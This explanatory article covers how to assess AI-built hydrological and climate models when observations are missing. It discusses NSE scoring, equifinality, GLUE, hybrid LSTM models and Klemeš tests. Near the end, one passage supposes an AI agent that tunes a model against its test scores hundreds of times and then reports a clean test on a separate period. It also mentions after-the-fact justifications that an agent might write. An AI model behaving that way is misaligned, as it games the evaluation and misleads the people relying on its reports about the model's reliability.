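# How to judge whether AI-built environmental models can be trusted without ground truth

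## What is an AI-built environmental model, and when is there no ground truth?

An environmental model is a set of calculations, almost always a computer program, that estimates some quantity in the natural world from other quantities that people have measured or assumed. Hydrologists use such models to predict river flow, air-quality agencies use them to estimate pollution on streets that have no monitor, and climate scientists use them to project temperatures decades ahead. These estimates inform flood warnings, building permits, water allocations and climate policy. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building these models.

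People usually test a model's predictions by comparing them with ground truth, meaning trustworthy observations of the quantity the model predicts. For many of the predictions people most want, nobody has such observations. This problem predates AI, and environmental modellers have argued about it for decades.

### One river basin

A river basin is the area of land that drains to a single point on a river. Take an invented one of 100 square kilometres, with a gauge at its outlet that records the flow. In a typical year 800 mm of rain falls on it, 500 mm evaporates from the soil and the plants, and 300 mm runs off down the river. In general,

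$$P = E + Q + \Delta S$$

where $P$ is rain and snow, $E$ is evaporation, $Q$ is river flow and $\Delta S$ is the change in the water that the soil and rock hold. Over the 100 square kilometres, 300 mm comes to 30 million cubic metres a year, an average flow of a little under one cubic metre per second.

A flood forecaster needs daily river flow, so the model has to represent how the basin stores water. One of the simplest models treats the soil as a single bucket. Each day the program adds the rain, subtracts the evaporation and sends whatever exceeds the bucket's capacity into the river. Suppose the capacity is 100 mm and the bucket holds 90 mm this morning. If 30 mm of rain falls and 3 mm evaporates, the total is 117 mm and 17 mm spills. Over a basin of 100 square kilometres, that is roughly 20 cubic metres per second for a day. With a capacity of 120 mm, the same storm would produce no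 flow.

Rain and evaporation are this model's inputs, which change daily and come from outside it. The capacity is a parameter, a number that stays fixed during a run and describes this particular basin. Nobody can measure it directly, because real soil does not have a single capacity as a bucket does. Modellers therefore calibrate the model, which means adjusting its parameters until its output matches observations, here the gauge record. A model like this one, with explicit equations for physical processes, is called process-based, even if the equations are crude.

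After calibration, a good match with the same gauge record proves little, since the modeller adjusted the model to get it. So modellers keep back part of the record, the held-out data, and score the model on that. A careful study splits the record in three. In one experiment in *HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which covered 531 US basins, an AI agent used 1999–2008 to train its models, 1980–1989 to choose between versions and 1989–1999 for the final evaluation. Choosing and final evaluation use separate periods because picking the version that does best on some data is itself a mild form of fitting to those data.

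### Scoring the model

The usual score for river flow is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{sim}}_t - Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t - \overline{Q^{\mathrm{obs}}})^2}$$

Here $Q^{\mathrm{sim}}_t$ is the simulated flow on day $t$, $Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t$ is the observed flow, and the bar marks the mean of the observations. The top of the fraction adds up the model's squared errors. The bottom adds up the squared errors of a lazy rival that predicts the observed mean every day. Five invented days, with flows in cubic metres per second, show how it works:

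| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed flow (mean 5) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 3 | |
| Simulated flow | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | |
| Squared error of the model | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Squared error of the mean | 9 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The NSE is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. A perfect simulation would score 1, predicting the observed mean every day would score 0, and a model worse than that would score below 0. If the model had simulated 5 instead of 8 on the third day, the sum of squared errors would rise from 6 to 27 and the NSE would fall to about 0.33. Because the formula squares the errors, the flood peak dominates the score, so a different score is probably better for studying drought.

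### Three kinds of AI-built model

An AI-built model is one whose equations, code, parameters or weights came mainly from an AI system. That covers three rather different things.

The oldest kind is a learned model, which fits the relation between inputs and output directly to data. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, April 2026) describes one example, the second version of Google's global flood model. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a memory forward from day to day, which suits rivers because today's flow depends on months of earlier weather. Its inputs are 92 fixed facts about each basin, such as slope, soil texture and forest cover, plus a year of daily weather and a weather forecast. Its output is daily flow up to seven days ahead. No equation in the network represents soil filling with water. Training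 adjusted its weights, the many numbers inside it, to fit river records from 1980 to 2023, except the years held out for testing. To test 2020, for example, the researchers also removed 2019 and 2021, because a network that takes in a year of weather could otherwise have picked up information from the neighbouring years. Flood Hub, Google's public flood-forecasting site, now uses the model, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026).

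The second kind is a model whose code an agent wrote. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a simulator, to carry out a task over many steps. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine, June 2026) describes how agents translated a 19,000-line model of how a plant canopy exchanges heat, water and carbon with the air. They translated it from Fortran, which most climate models still use, into JAX, a Python library that can compute how each output responds to each parameter, which makes calibration much faster. The agents worked through the modules in order of dependency, ran each new module on inputs recorded from the Fortran version, and repaired it until the outputs agreed. Agents can also write a model with no original, as they did for the Earth system model in *legoESM* (2026), after human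 scientists wrote its specification.

Lahlou and colleagues call the Fortran output "scientific ground truth". It is a useful reference, but the Fortran program is itself a model, and a faithful copy will reproduce any mistakes in its physics. This can be hard to see from the scores. In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a much larger land model in JAX and computed the NSE against the original program's output, where a hydrologist would use the observed flow. That is the right test of a copy, but a reader who sees only an NSE close to 1 could easily mistake it for agreement with nature.

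In the third kind, an agent gathers the data, chooses the settings and calibrates the parameters for a model that people wrote years ago, without changing its code. *AQUAH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, August 2025) presents an agent that turns a one-sentence request, for example about the Little Bighorn basin, into a finished run of CREST, a flood model that US forecasters use. In *HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, May 2026), agents calibrate CREST against gauge records.

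The boundaries between these kinds are loose. In *HydroAIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that write and train learned river models, which belongs to both the first and second kinds. It still helps to ask where observations entered each model. They shaped everything in Google's flood model. They influenced the translated canopy model only through whatever testing the original had undergone, and they set the parameters of the calibrated CREST but none of its equations.

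### How the truth goes missing

Suppose the authority in charge of the invented basin wants to know how big its floods will be in 2100 so it can decide how high to build a levee. A gauge will eventually measure those floods, but the authority has to decide long before then. Climate projections are the best-known example of predicting quantities that can't be observed yet.

Ground truth can be missing because nobody has taken a measurement. Much of the world's river network has no gauges, though anyone with the money could measure those rivers. Deep groundwater is harder to observe, since every observation needs a borehole and the rock between boreholes stays unseen. *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* describes an expansion of Google Research's forecasts to nearly 250,000 points. Some of these are "virtual gauges" whose forecasts are unverified, in some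 cases because there were no data to check them against. Google Research describes a similar difficulty with urban flash floods in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, since the gauges that supply training data are in rivers and city streets have no gauges.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much accuracy their model loses without a basin's own gauge records. At seven days ahead, its median NSE was 0.64 in basins whose earlier or later records were in the training data, and 0.48 in basins whose records the researchers withheld entirely. The withheld basins do have gauges, which the researchers needed to score the forecasts, so 0.48 is an estimate for ungauged rivers based on gauged ones. The test in *AIFL* (2026), another global LSTM for rivers, covers 2,003 basins from January 2021 to September 2024. All of them had flow records from before that period, so the test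 supports forecasts for new dates but provides no evidence about new rivers.

Suppose the authority bans irrigation pumping, and summer flow rises by a tenth over the next five years. Whether the ban caused the rise depends on what the flow would have been without it, over the same five years and with the same weather. No gauge can record that. Most questions about whether a policy worked have this form, and so does every comparison of two options when the authority will choose only one. A model can simulate both options, but at most one of the simulations can be checked against observations.

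Finally, some quantities exist today and leave traces, but people can only infer them. Say a factory has leaked solvent into the ground under the basin, and the regulator wants to know the total mass of solvent there. Monitoring wells measure the concentration at only a few points, so to estimate the mass, an engineer has to assume the shape of the polluted zone, the share of the rock that is water-filled pore space, and the average concentration between the wells. A zone of 50,000 cubic metres with 30% pore space and an average of 2 grams per cubic metre of water holds 30 kg. With 20% and 1 gram, which might fit the same measurements equally well, it holds 10 kg. Scoring a model against either figure would partly test whether it agrees with the engineer's assumptions.

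River flow data are also partly inferred. Most gauges record the water level, and hydrologists convert it to flow with a curve built from occasional direct measurements. Treating the result as ground truth means judging that the conversion is good enough. It usually is for ordinary flows, but it may not be for an extreme flood that nobody measured directly.

Several of these gaps can affect the same prediction. For example, a model might predict flood risk in 2100, in a river basin with no gauges, under a policy that the government may never adopt.

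### Hurricanes, where the score comes within days

Weather forecasting is the opposite case because its forecasts can soon be checked against observations, which explains much of why AI has won trust there so quickly. A hurricane forecast gives a storm's position and wind speed at a given hour, and that hour arrives within about five days. The US National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes a file of the errors in its Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970. The observations are imperfect, and forecast centres revise their real-time estimates of a storm's position afterwards, but according to the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, the revisions usually make only minor differences to a season's error statistics.

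Google DeepMind's hurricane model has gone through this process in public. The company trained it on global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The 2026 season was a harder test, because nobody can train a model on storms that have not happened yet. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, used figures from a former branch chief of the centre to report that, through 6 September, the model's errors in predicting a storm's track five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the centre's official forecasts. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

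In early October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but forecasters also had scores from the whole season. By 16 October, Lowry was already discussing comparisons of how the competing AI models had performed, in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

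Quick scoring also exposes bad models. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model forecast storm tracks well, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than quoting what is normal for such storms. Lowry writes that the centre's developers released a correction in August 2026 that cut the error on the 2025 storms by a factor of three. Without observed wind speeds, people could have trusted the strength forecasts because the track forecasts were good.

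Google DeepMind also admits that it does not fully understand how its model gets storm strength right from data on a coarse grid of 28 km squares, when specialists had thought that fine detail was essential. Forecasters can accept this because the model's errors are on public record. The authority with the levee has no such record, and would lack one even if a person had written its model. It does have a gauge, some decades of past flows, the laws of physics and perhaps several models to compare. Can any of these replace a record of errors?

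## Why does a good fit to past data not show that a model is right?

The levee authority's gauge is the most obvious substitute for a record of errors, but a calibrated model can reproduce decades of past floods and still be wrong about the floods of 2100. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that inferring a model's reliability from its fit to past data is a logical mistake, which more data cannot repair. They were responding to scientists and government agencies who habitually called models "verified" or "validated". Many of their examples concern a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

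### The case against verification

To verify a statement is to establish that it is true. According to Oreskes and colleagues, this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing unstated can affect the outcome. In their example, an author promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains the next day. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty. The author meant the promise but had left because of a death in the family, which the promise did not allow for. Mathematics and formal logic are closed systems, so people can prove results in them. They can sometimes verify a purely mathematical part of a computer program in the same way.

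A model of a real place is open, partly because it needs parameters that nobody knows completely. A groundwater model divides the rock into blocks that may be metres or kilometres wide, and it needs a number for how easily water passes through each one. Field measurements usually cover a much smaller volume, and most blocks have none. Drilling enough holes to measure them all might change the rock. The equations also treat rock as a continuous material, which loses the detail of how water moves from pore to pore. Even the observations depend on assumptions, as when a hydrologist converts a water level to a flow. Philosophers call these extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses.

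Errors in auxiliary hypotheses can cancel, as in the bucket model from the invented basin. Suppose the soil can really hold 105 mm of water and holds 90 mm this morning. A storm brings 30 mm, 3 mm evaporates and 12 mm runs off. The rain gauge catches only five-sixths of the rain, so the model receives 25 mm. A modeller who adjusts the capacity to match the river will settle on 100 mm, because 90 + 25 − 3 − 100 is also 12. The model then matches the runoff exactly, although both its rain and its capacity are wrong. In a 60 mm storm with the same initial soil water and evaporation, 42 mm runs off but the model gives 37. If the authority then replaces the faulty gauge, the model gives 47 mm for that storm and 17 mm for the small storm, so better rain data worsen its fit to the storm it used to match exactly.

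The logical problem is more general than cancelling errors. If a model and its inputs are right, the model's output will match the observations. Concluding from a match that the model is right is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In the rainy-day example, the same mistake would be to find the author at home working on the paper and conclude that it must be raining, when the weather could be fine. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model's central idea, a parameter or the data.

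Testing a model on held-out data does not show that it is right if the modeller then adjusts it to fit those data. In 1994, hydrologists were already calibrating models on the first part of a record, running them on the second part and calling the second step "verification". Oreskes and colleagues point out that the second comparison usually went badly and that the modeller then adjusted the parameters again, which turned the second step into more calibration. They borrow a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who calls a theory empirically adequate if it fits what people can observe, whether or not it is true of what they can't. Oreskes and colleagues say that a model that needs new adjustments whenever new data arrive has "forced empirical adequacy". They ask readers to imagine hearing that phrase, instead of "verified", about the model behind a nuclear waste site.

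A modeller who tests once on held-out data and then leaves the parameters alone avoids this problem. The test is real evidence, but only about conditions like those in the record. An error too small to notice over thirty years can grow large over three hundred, and the basin itself can change. Post-audits of groundwater models, which compare an old forecast with what happened years later, gave some direct evidence of this. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future. Some of the modellers had misunderstood how the system worked, some had failed to foresee changes such as a shift in climate, and several had calibrated on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five is a small sample, and hydrologists may be more likely to audit a model they already suspect, but this is still a poor record for models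 that had matched the past.

A match with past data still makes a model more probable, though not certain. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation, and it grows with the number and variety of matches. For the levee, correctly simulating one flood that came after a big change in land use would probably add more support than matching twenty more ordinary years.

They reserve another word, bench-marking, for comparing a program's numerical solution with an exact mathematical solution to the same equations. In surveying, a benchmark is an accepted reference point whose absolute value nobody can know. A program that fails the comparison probably has a fault, but passing doesn't show that the equations describe the rock. The comparison also can't cover cases that have no exact solution, which are the main reason people write numerical programs. Lahlou and colleagues' agents did something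 close to bench-marking when they compared their JAX canopy model with the Fortran original.

The argument's weakness is that it applies to all of science. Its proponents accept that no scientific hypothesis can be verified, so the argument can't explain why people rightly trust the physics of planetary orbits much more than a hasty groundwater model. Its practical content is in the additional claims that errors cancel unnoticed, that modellers retune after a failed test, and that natural systems change. These are factual claims, and whether they hold varies from model to model.

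### Should anyone call a model "validated"?

Hydrologists had begun to object to the words "validation" and "verification" before 1994. In *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that scientists can show a theory to be invalid but never valid. They wanted their field to stop using both words, mainly because the public hears "validated" as "correct", whatever caveats the experts attach.

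In an article the year before, they had found colleagues using "validation" in two misleading ways. Some meant only that a model's predictions agreed with data. Others meant that the model accurately represented physical reality, and official definitions encouraged this second use. The US Department of Energy, for example, defined validation as determining that a code or model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

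In *Testing ecological models*, the ecologist Edward Rykiel (1996) defends the word "validation" and defines it as showing that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. Before testing, the modeller has to specify the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet and the context in which it will operate, including everything the modeller assumes will stay the same. Rykiel's example is a model of the vegetation on Mount St Helens that leaves out volcanic eruptions. A modeller could validate it for the years between eruptions, but that would not show that it can predict how plants return after one.

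Rykiel also thinks that changing the vocabulary would achieve little, because English dictionaries treat "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms, so "confirmed" would mislead the public just as "validated" does. Explaining the technical meaning would be better. Rykiel suggests, as a starting point for a shared standard, that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95% confidence interval of the observations 75% of the time, but admits that any such figure is a convention, like the 0.05 threshold in statistics.

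Rykiel agrees that a model can predict well with the wrong mechanism, so a good match with data can't show that its scientific content is correct. Rykiel credits an earlier ecologist, Hal Caswell, with the idea that the same model could succeed as a predictor and fail as a theory.

Rykiel's position is more convincing for routine prediction. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's river flow doesn't need a true theory of the basin. They can reasonably call a model validated for flows up to seven days ahead on rivers with gauges, provided they state its score. Refusing to call the model validated because it isn't true would put it in the same category as an untested model.

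But Rykiel's definition requires a modeller to validate a model again when the context changes. The levee authority wants to predict floods in 2100, under a different climate and perhaps after the forest has gone, and nobody has the data to repeat the test in that context. For predictions like this one, Rykiel's rule therefore leads to the same conclusion as the argument of Oreskes and colleagues, that the model cannot be validated. They also noticed a gap in the idea of adequacy for a purpose. The Yucca Mountain scientists had defined their purpose as compliance with federal regulations, so a model could be adequate for it even if the regulations were inadequate. Rykiel also admits that ecological modellers seldom state their criteria or their context, without which the word "validated" conveys almost nothing.

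### Two models that fit equally well

A model could fit past data and still be wrong. Environmental modellers worry more specifically that, for most basins, many different models fit the past data about equally well but give different predictions of what will happen next.

Consider a wetter basin than the one with the levee. On average 1,000 mm of rain falls each year and 400 mm leaves by the river. The remaining 600 mm must go somewhere else. It can evaporate, or it can leak into deep rock and leave the basin underground without passing the gauge. If the soil's store of water is steady over many years, the water balance becomes

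$$P = E + Q + L$$

where $L$ is deep leakage, which here is also the recharge of the deep groundwater. Model A has no leakage, so evaporation takes all 600 mm. Model B has 450 mm of evaporation and 150 mm of leakage. Both give a river flow of exactly 400 mm. Now a company proposes to clear the forest, which would cut evaporation by a third.

| Millimetres per year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
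| Evaporation before clearing | 600 | 450 |
| Deep leakage | 0 | 150 |
| River flow before clearing | 400 | 400 |
| Evaporation after clearing | 400 | 300 |
| River flow after clearing | 600 | 550 |

Model A predicts that river flow will rise by half, and model B by three-eighths. That difference may be tolerable for flood planning. The models differ far more for anyone who wants to pump the deep groundwater, which gets no refill in model A and 150 mm a year in model B.

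The table's figures for B after the clearing depend on the assumption that leakage stays at 150 mm. If the extra water divided between the river and the deep rock in the same proportions as before, leakage would rise to 191 mm and river flow only to 509 mm. The old flow record fits this version equally well. Any values for evaporation and leakage that add up to 600 mm fit the record, because there is one equation and two unknowns. Another twenty years of the same average flow would not show which pair is right, but measurements of evaporation or deep groundwater would help.

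This situation is called equifinality. The British hydrologist Keith Beven brought the word into environmental modelling in 1993 from the study of landforms, where it meant that different histories can produce similar landscapes. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2005), Beven argues that hydrologists should expect it as the normal case. Modellers add parameters to represent more processes, usually without collecting new data to set them. He argues that even a mathematically perfect model would have rivals, because the rain data used to drive it and the flow data used to test it contain errors. One symptom of equifinality is that the best-fitting parameter set tends to change when the modeller calibrates on a different period.

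Many hydrologists respond by searching harder for the single best parameter set. Beven thinks this hides the problem, because the best set may beat thousands of others by a margin far smaller than the errors in the data. He sees the sets that fit about equally well as competing hypotheses about how the basin works, like models A and B, and thinks a modeller should use all of them to make the prediction.

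Under equifinality, several models fit the data, but the data can still rule out many others. Beven recounts a 1968 study in which the geophysicist Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior. Press tested them against 97 of the periods at which the planet vibrates, the travel times of seismic waves, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia. Six models passed, and Press discarded three of those as implausible. These varied observations ruled out nearly all the random models, along with the standard model of the day, but still left more than one possible answer.

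### GLUE, a method that keeps all the acceptable models

In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a procedure for working with many models at once, called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, or GLUE. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a feasible range for each parameter, for example 50 to 300 mm for the capacity of the bucket, and draw thousands or millions of parameter sets at random from those ranges.
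2. Run the model with every set over the calibration period.
3. Score each run against the observations, for example with the NSE.
4. Reject every set whose score falls below a chosen threshold. Beven calls the remaining sets "behavioural".
5. Give each surviving set a weight that increases with its score, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
6. Run all the survivors for the new conditions. Sort their predictions from low to high and add up the weights along the way. The values at which the running total reaches 5% and 95% are the prediction bounds.

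In an invented example, a modeller draws only four parameter sets, uses an NSE threshold of 0.6 and makes the weights proportional to the NSE.

| Parameter set | NSE | Weight | Predicted flood peak (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 140 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 180 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 (rejected) | 260 |

The bounds are 100 and 180 cubic metres per second. A modeller who had kept only the best set would have reported 100, and the authority would have built a much lower levee.

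Statisticians dislike step 5 because in statistics a likelihood is the probability of the observations if the model and its parameters are right. The weights in the table are only rescaled scores, which critics call informal likelihoods. Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, concluded that GLUE fails to achieve its purpose with an informal likelihood. The conference version (2008) uses a simple linear model of rainfall and runoff, for which standard statistics can supply the correct uncertainty ranges. GLUE's ranges generally differed from the correct ones.

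The size of the disagreement is easy to underestimate. If a model's daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the formal likelihood of a parameter set, at its best-fitting error variance, is proportional to

$$(\sigma_e^2)^{-T/2}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors and $T$ is the number of days. Error variance is proportional to 1 − NSE if the errors average zero, so it is 0.15 for set 1 and 0.20 for set 2, in the same units. Over one year of daily data, set 1 is then (0.20/0.15)^182.5 times as likely as set 2, a factor of about 6 × 10²². GLUE gave them weights of 0.36 and 0.34. The formal method would put practically all the weight on set 1, and the range from 100 to 180 would disappear, leaving 100 plus or minus the model's usual daily error.

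Neither answer looks sensible for a real river. A model that is too low today is usually too low tomorrow, so its daily errors aren't independent. If 365 days carry as much information as 20 independent ones, the factor drops to about 18, which is far from GLUE's near-equality and even further from 6 × 10²².

Beven had already answered earlier critics who made the same complaint. GLUE accepts a formal likelihood if the modeller can justify one, so he regards the formal method as a special case. His main objection is that the formal calculation treats the model as correct apart from errors that behave like measurement noise. This holds in a computer experiment, because the researcher generated the "observations" from the model. In real basins the size, direction and pattern of the errors change with the weather, and a statistical description of the errors can hide faults in the model's structure.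 He agrees with the statisticians about short-range forecasting, where new observations keep correcting the model and the aim is the best forecast rather than a realistic account of the basin.

He also concedes that GLUE's bounds depend on the threshold, the weighting and the range of models tried, and don't guarantee that any given share of future observations will fall inside. The bounds can even miss every observation in the calibration period while each surviving model stays within its permitted error. To address this, he proposes that modellers set the permitted error in advance, based on what they know about the data, and accept that sometimes no model will survive.

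The critics are therefore right that nobody should read GLUE's 5% and 95% bounds as probabilities. For the levee, though, the formal method is no safer, because it gets its narrow range by assuming that the model's structure is right, which is in doubt. GLUE's range is best understood as the spread of the acceptable models among those the modeller tried. Step 1 severely limits this range, because sampling even a million parameter sets for a model without deep leakage will never produce model B.

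### Learned and hybrid models have the same problem

Learned models have no equations for evaporation or leakage, and training them on data from many basins rules out many relations that would fit only one. Schmidt, Heße and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Applying Machine Learning Models for Hydrological Inference*, tested whether equifinality disappears in such models. They used 29,248 floods from 374 German river basins between 1950 and 2010. For each flood they had the rain, soil moisture and temperature on that day and averaged over periods of up to a week before, plus fixed basin properties such as slope. They divided the floods into eight groups, by four regions and two seasons, and fitted three models to each group: a neural network, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and a linear regression.

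The neural network and the random forest predicted the size of held-out floods better than the regression, but all three had similar accuracy. The researchers then tested how heavily each model depended on each input by shuffling that input's values and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. The random forest and the regression relied mainly on rain and fixed features of the basin, whereas the neural network relied mostly on soil moisture.

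The three models agreed on some basic patterns. For example, rain mattered less towards the north in all of them, which fits the flatter land there. Beyond that, Schmidt and colleagues could not draw hydrological conclusions, because each model supported a different explanation. Part of the disagreement may come from the shuffling, since rain wets the soil and a model can get much the same information from rain or soil moisture. The researchers warn that the method may be biased and recommend using several methods. But that doesn't help a user who needs a prediction for a different climate. If heavier storms start to fall on drier soils, a model that depends on rain and one that depends on soil moisture will probably give different predictions, even though they scored about the same on past floods.

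These were small models by today's standards, and later work has moved towards hybrid models, which combine a neural network with a process-based model. The aim is to get the network's accuracy while keeping equations that a hydrologist can read. In one common design, an LSTM reads the weather and resets the process-based model's parameters every day, so the bucket might have a capacity of 100 mm on Monday and 130 mm on Tuesday. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) explores this design. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, examines how much of the physics remains once the network can change the parameters at will.

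Their measure is entropy, which describes how widely a set of values spreads:

$$H(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

Here $X$ is the set of values that the LSTM carries in memory from day to day, and $p$ is their probability density over the test period. $H$ is a large negative number when those values hardly change and rises as they vary more. The researchers reasoned that an LSTM attached to a correct process-based model has nothing to correct, so its memory will change little, while one attached to a wrong model has to keep compensating. They first measured the spread of the daily parameters, but that was unfair when comparing models with different numbers of parameters.

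Álvarez Chaves and colleagues tested the measure on a case where they knew the truth. They wrote a model with a single store of water, fixed its three parameters and ran it on real British weather data to produce artificial river flow. They then trained an LSTM alone, and LSTMs attached to four process-based models, to reproduce that flow.

| What the researchers trained | NSE | Entropy of the LSTM's memory (nats) |
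|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 1.00 | −24.5 |
| LSTM with the true model | 1.00 | −43.9 |
| LSTM with the true model plus a needless parameter | 1.00 | −43.0 |
| LSTM with one store and the wrong outflow rule | 1.00 | −21.1 |
| LSTM with two stores and the wrong outflow rule | 0.99 | −16.1 |

Entropy distinguishes these five models but NSE does not, even though two of them contain the wrong physics. With the true model, the LSTM held the parameters almost constant at their correct values. When the model had an unnecessary parameter, the LSTM set it to zero. When the equations were wrong, it kept changing how fast the stores drained, slower in dry spells and faster in floods, which hid the error.

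The researchers then applied three process-based models to 671 real British basins, where nobody knows the true model. One, called SHM, is a conventional design with several stores, and another is a single bucket. The third, called Nonsense, is deliberately absurd. Rain goes straight into the deepest store, then travels up through the soil before it reaches the river.

| Process-based model | Median NSE with fixed parameters | Median NSE with an LSTM setting the parameters | Median entropy of the LSTM's memory (nats) |
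|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.865 | −151.2 |
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 | −113.1 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 | −111.0 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 | −128.2 |

With fixed parameters, the models rank as a hydrologist would expect. When the LSTM sets the parameters, the Nonsense model scores 0.801 and the simple bucket beats the more realistic model. In 91% of the basins, the LSTM alone had the lowest entropy, which the researchers interpret to mean that none of the three sets of physics made its task easier. When they examined the Nonsense hybrid in one basin, they found that the LSTM had adjusted the parameters to bypass some of the stores. The model then behaved roughly like a single bucket with a delay, although its equations still described water moving up through the soil.

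A good score is therefore no evidence that the physics written into a hybrid model improves its predictions. According to Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, the 2024 study also showed that even hybrids with the wrong physics could agree well with outside data. They say this weakened a common defence of hybrids, that their internal quantities, such as evaporation, agree with satellite estimates not used in training.

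The entropy measure helps to expose the problem, but it can't show that a model is right. Among the three real-data hybrids, Nonsense had the lowest median entropy, apparently because its chain of stores was the easiest for the LSTM to reshape. Low entropy in a real basin may mean that the physics is right or that the network has found an easy way around it, and the researchers had to inspect the daily parameters to tell which. In the artificial test, all the models scored equally well, a condition that the real basins don't meet. The networks also learned from river flow alone. Training them on a second measured quantity as well, such as soil moisture, would probably rule out some rival explanations, just as measuring evaporation would help to distinguish models A and B.

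### Which of these arguments depend on who built the model

The logical arguments against treating a good fit as proof are the same whether a hydrologist, an AI agent or a training run produced the model. Inferring that a model is right because it fits the data is still affirming the consequent. The basin is still an open system, and models A and B still fit the flow record equally well.

Forced empirical adequacy does depend on the builder, because it results from how the builder works. A hydrologist may retune a model a few times after failed tests, and will usually know they have done so. An agent can calibrate, test and adjust a model hundreds of times overnight, and each time it uses the test scores to choose between versions, it fits the model slightly to the test data. These small effects add up, yet the agent's final report may describe a successful test on a separate period. Users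 of an AI-built model therefore need to know how often the system saw the test scores, and preferably to hold some data that it could not access. The separate evaluation period in Fang and colleagues' experiment guards against this problem only if the agent never uses it to choose between versions.

Who or what built a model also affects how well its auxiliary hypotheses can be justified. Rykiel wants modellers to justify a model's structure as well as test its output, and he calls this conceptual validity. Someone who wrote a process-based model can usually explain why it leaves out deep leakage, even if the reason is poor. A learned model has no list of assumptions to defend, so there is mainly the output to test. Code from an agent contains explicit equations, but possibly nobody decided to leave out the leakage. If the agent writes a plausible justification afterwards, that is weak evidence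 of why the equations look as they do.

AI could ease or worsen the problem of equifinality. An LSTM has far more adjustable parameters than a bucket model, which leaves room for more rival explanations. But modellers using GLUE have mostly varied the parameters of one or two existing models, because writing a new model took so long. An agent can write one model with deep leakage and one without in an afternoon, so its search could include model B. The agent will probably look for model B only if someone asks for rival models that fit equally well, because an agent told to maximise the NSE has no reason to keep looking once it has found model A.

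Of the evidence here, only the post-audits come entirely from models people built. They compared the models' forecasts with what happened years later, and AI-built models are too new for anyone to have done the same for them.

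## How far can held-out observations stand in for the missing truth?

The levee authority can't yet check its model's predictions for 2100, but it can test the model on data it already has. If it worries that a model calibrated in today's climate will fail in a drier one, it can calibrate the model on the wettest years in the gauge record and score it on the driest. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a hierarchy of such tests, with harder tests for harder modelling tasks.

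### The Klemeš tests

Each test holds back observations that resemble the ones nobody has.

| Test | Calibrate on | Score on | Missing truth it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of a basin's record | The rest of that record | Flow on other dates, in the same basin and climate |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years | Dry years, or the reverse | Flow in a changed climate |
| Proxy-basin | Basin A | Basin B | Flow in a river with no gauge |
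| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years in basin A | Dry years in basin B | Flow in a river with no gauge, in a changed climate |

Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996) built on this scheme in *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* to compare three models on three basins in Zimbabwe.

Held-out observations still leave some predictions untested. To test predictions about a pumping ban, the authority could find a basin where a ban began halfway through the record, calibrate the model on the years before and score it on the years after. That would test the model's predicted flows under a ban, but not its estimate of what the flow would have been without one. Hardly any site has a direct observation of the mass of solvent underground to hold back.

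Klemeš regarded passing all the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. A differential test can only check a model under conditions in the record. If the driest decade had 15% less rain than the wettest, passing is weak evidence that the model would work after a 30% fall in rainfall.

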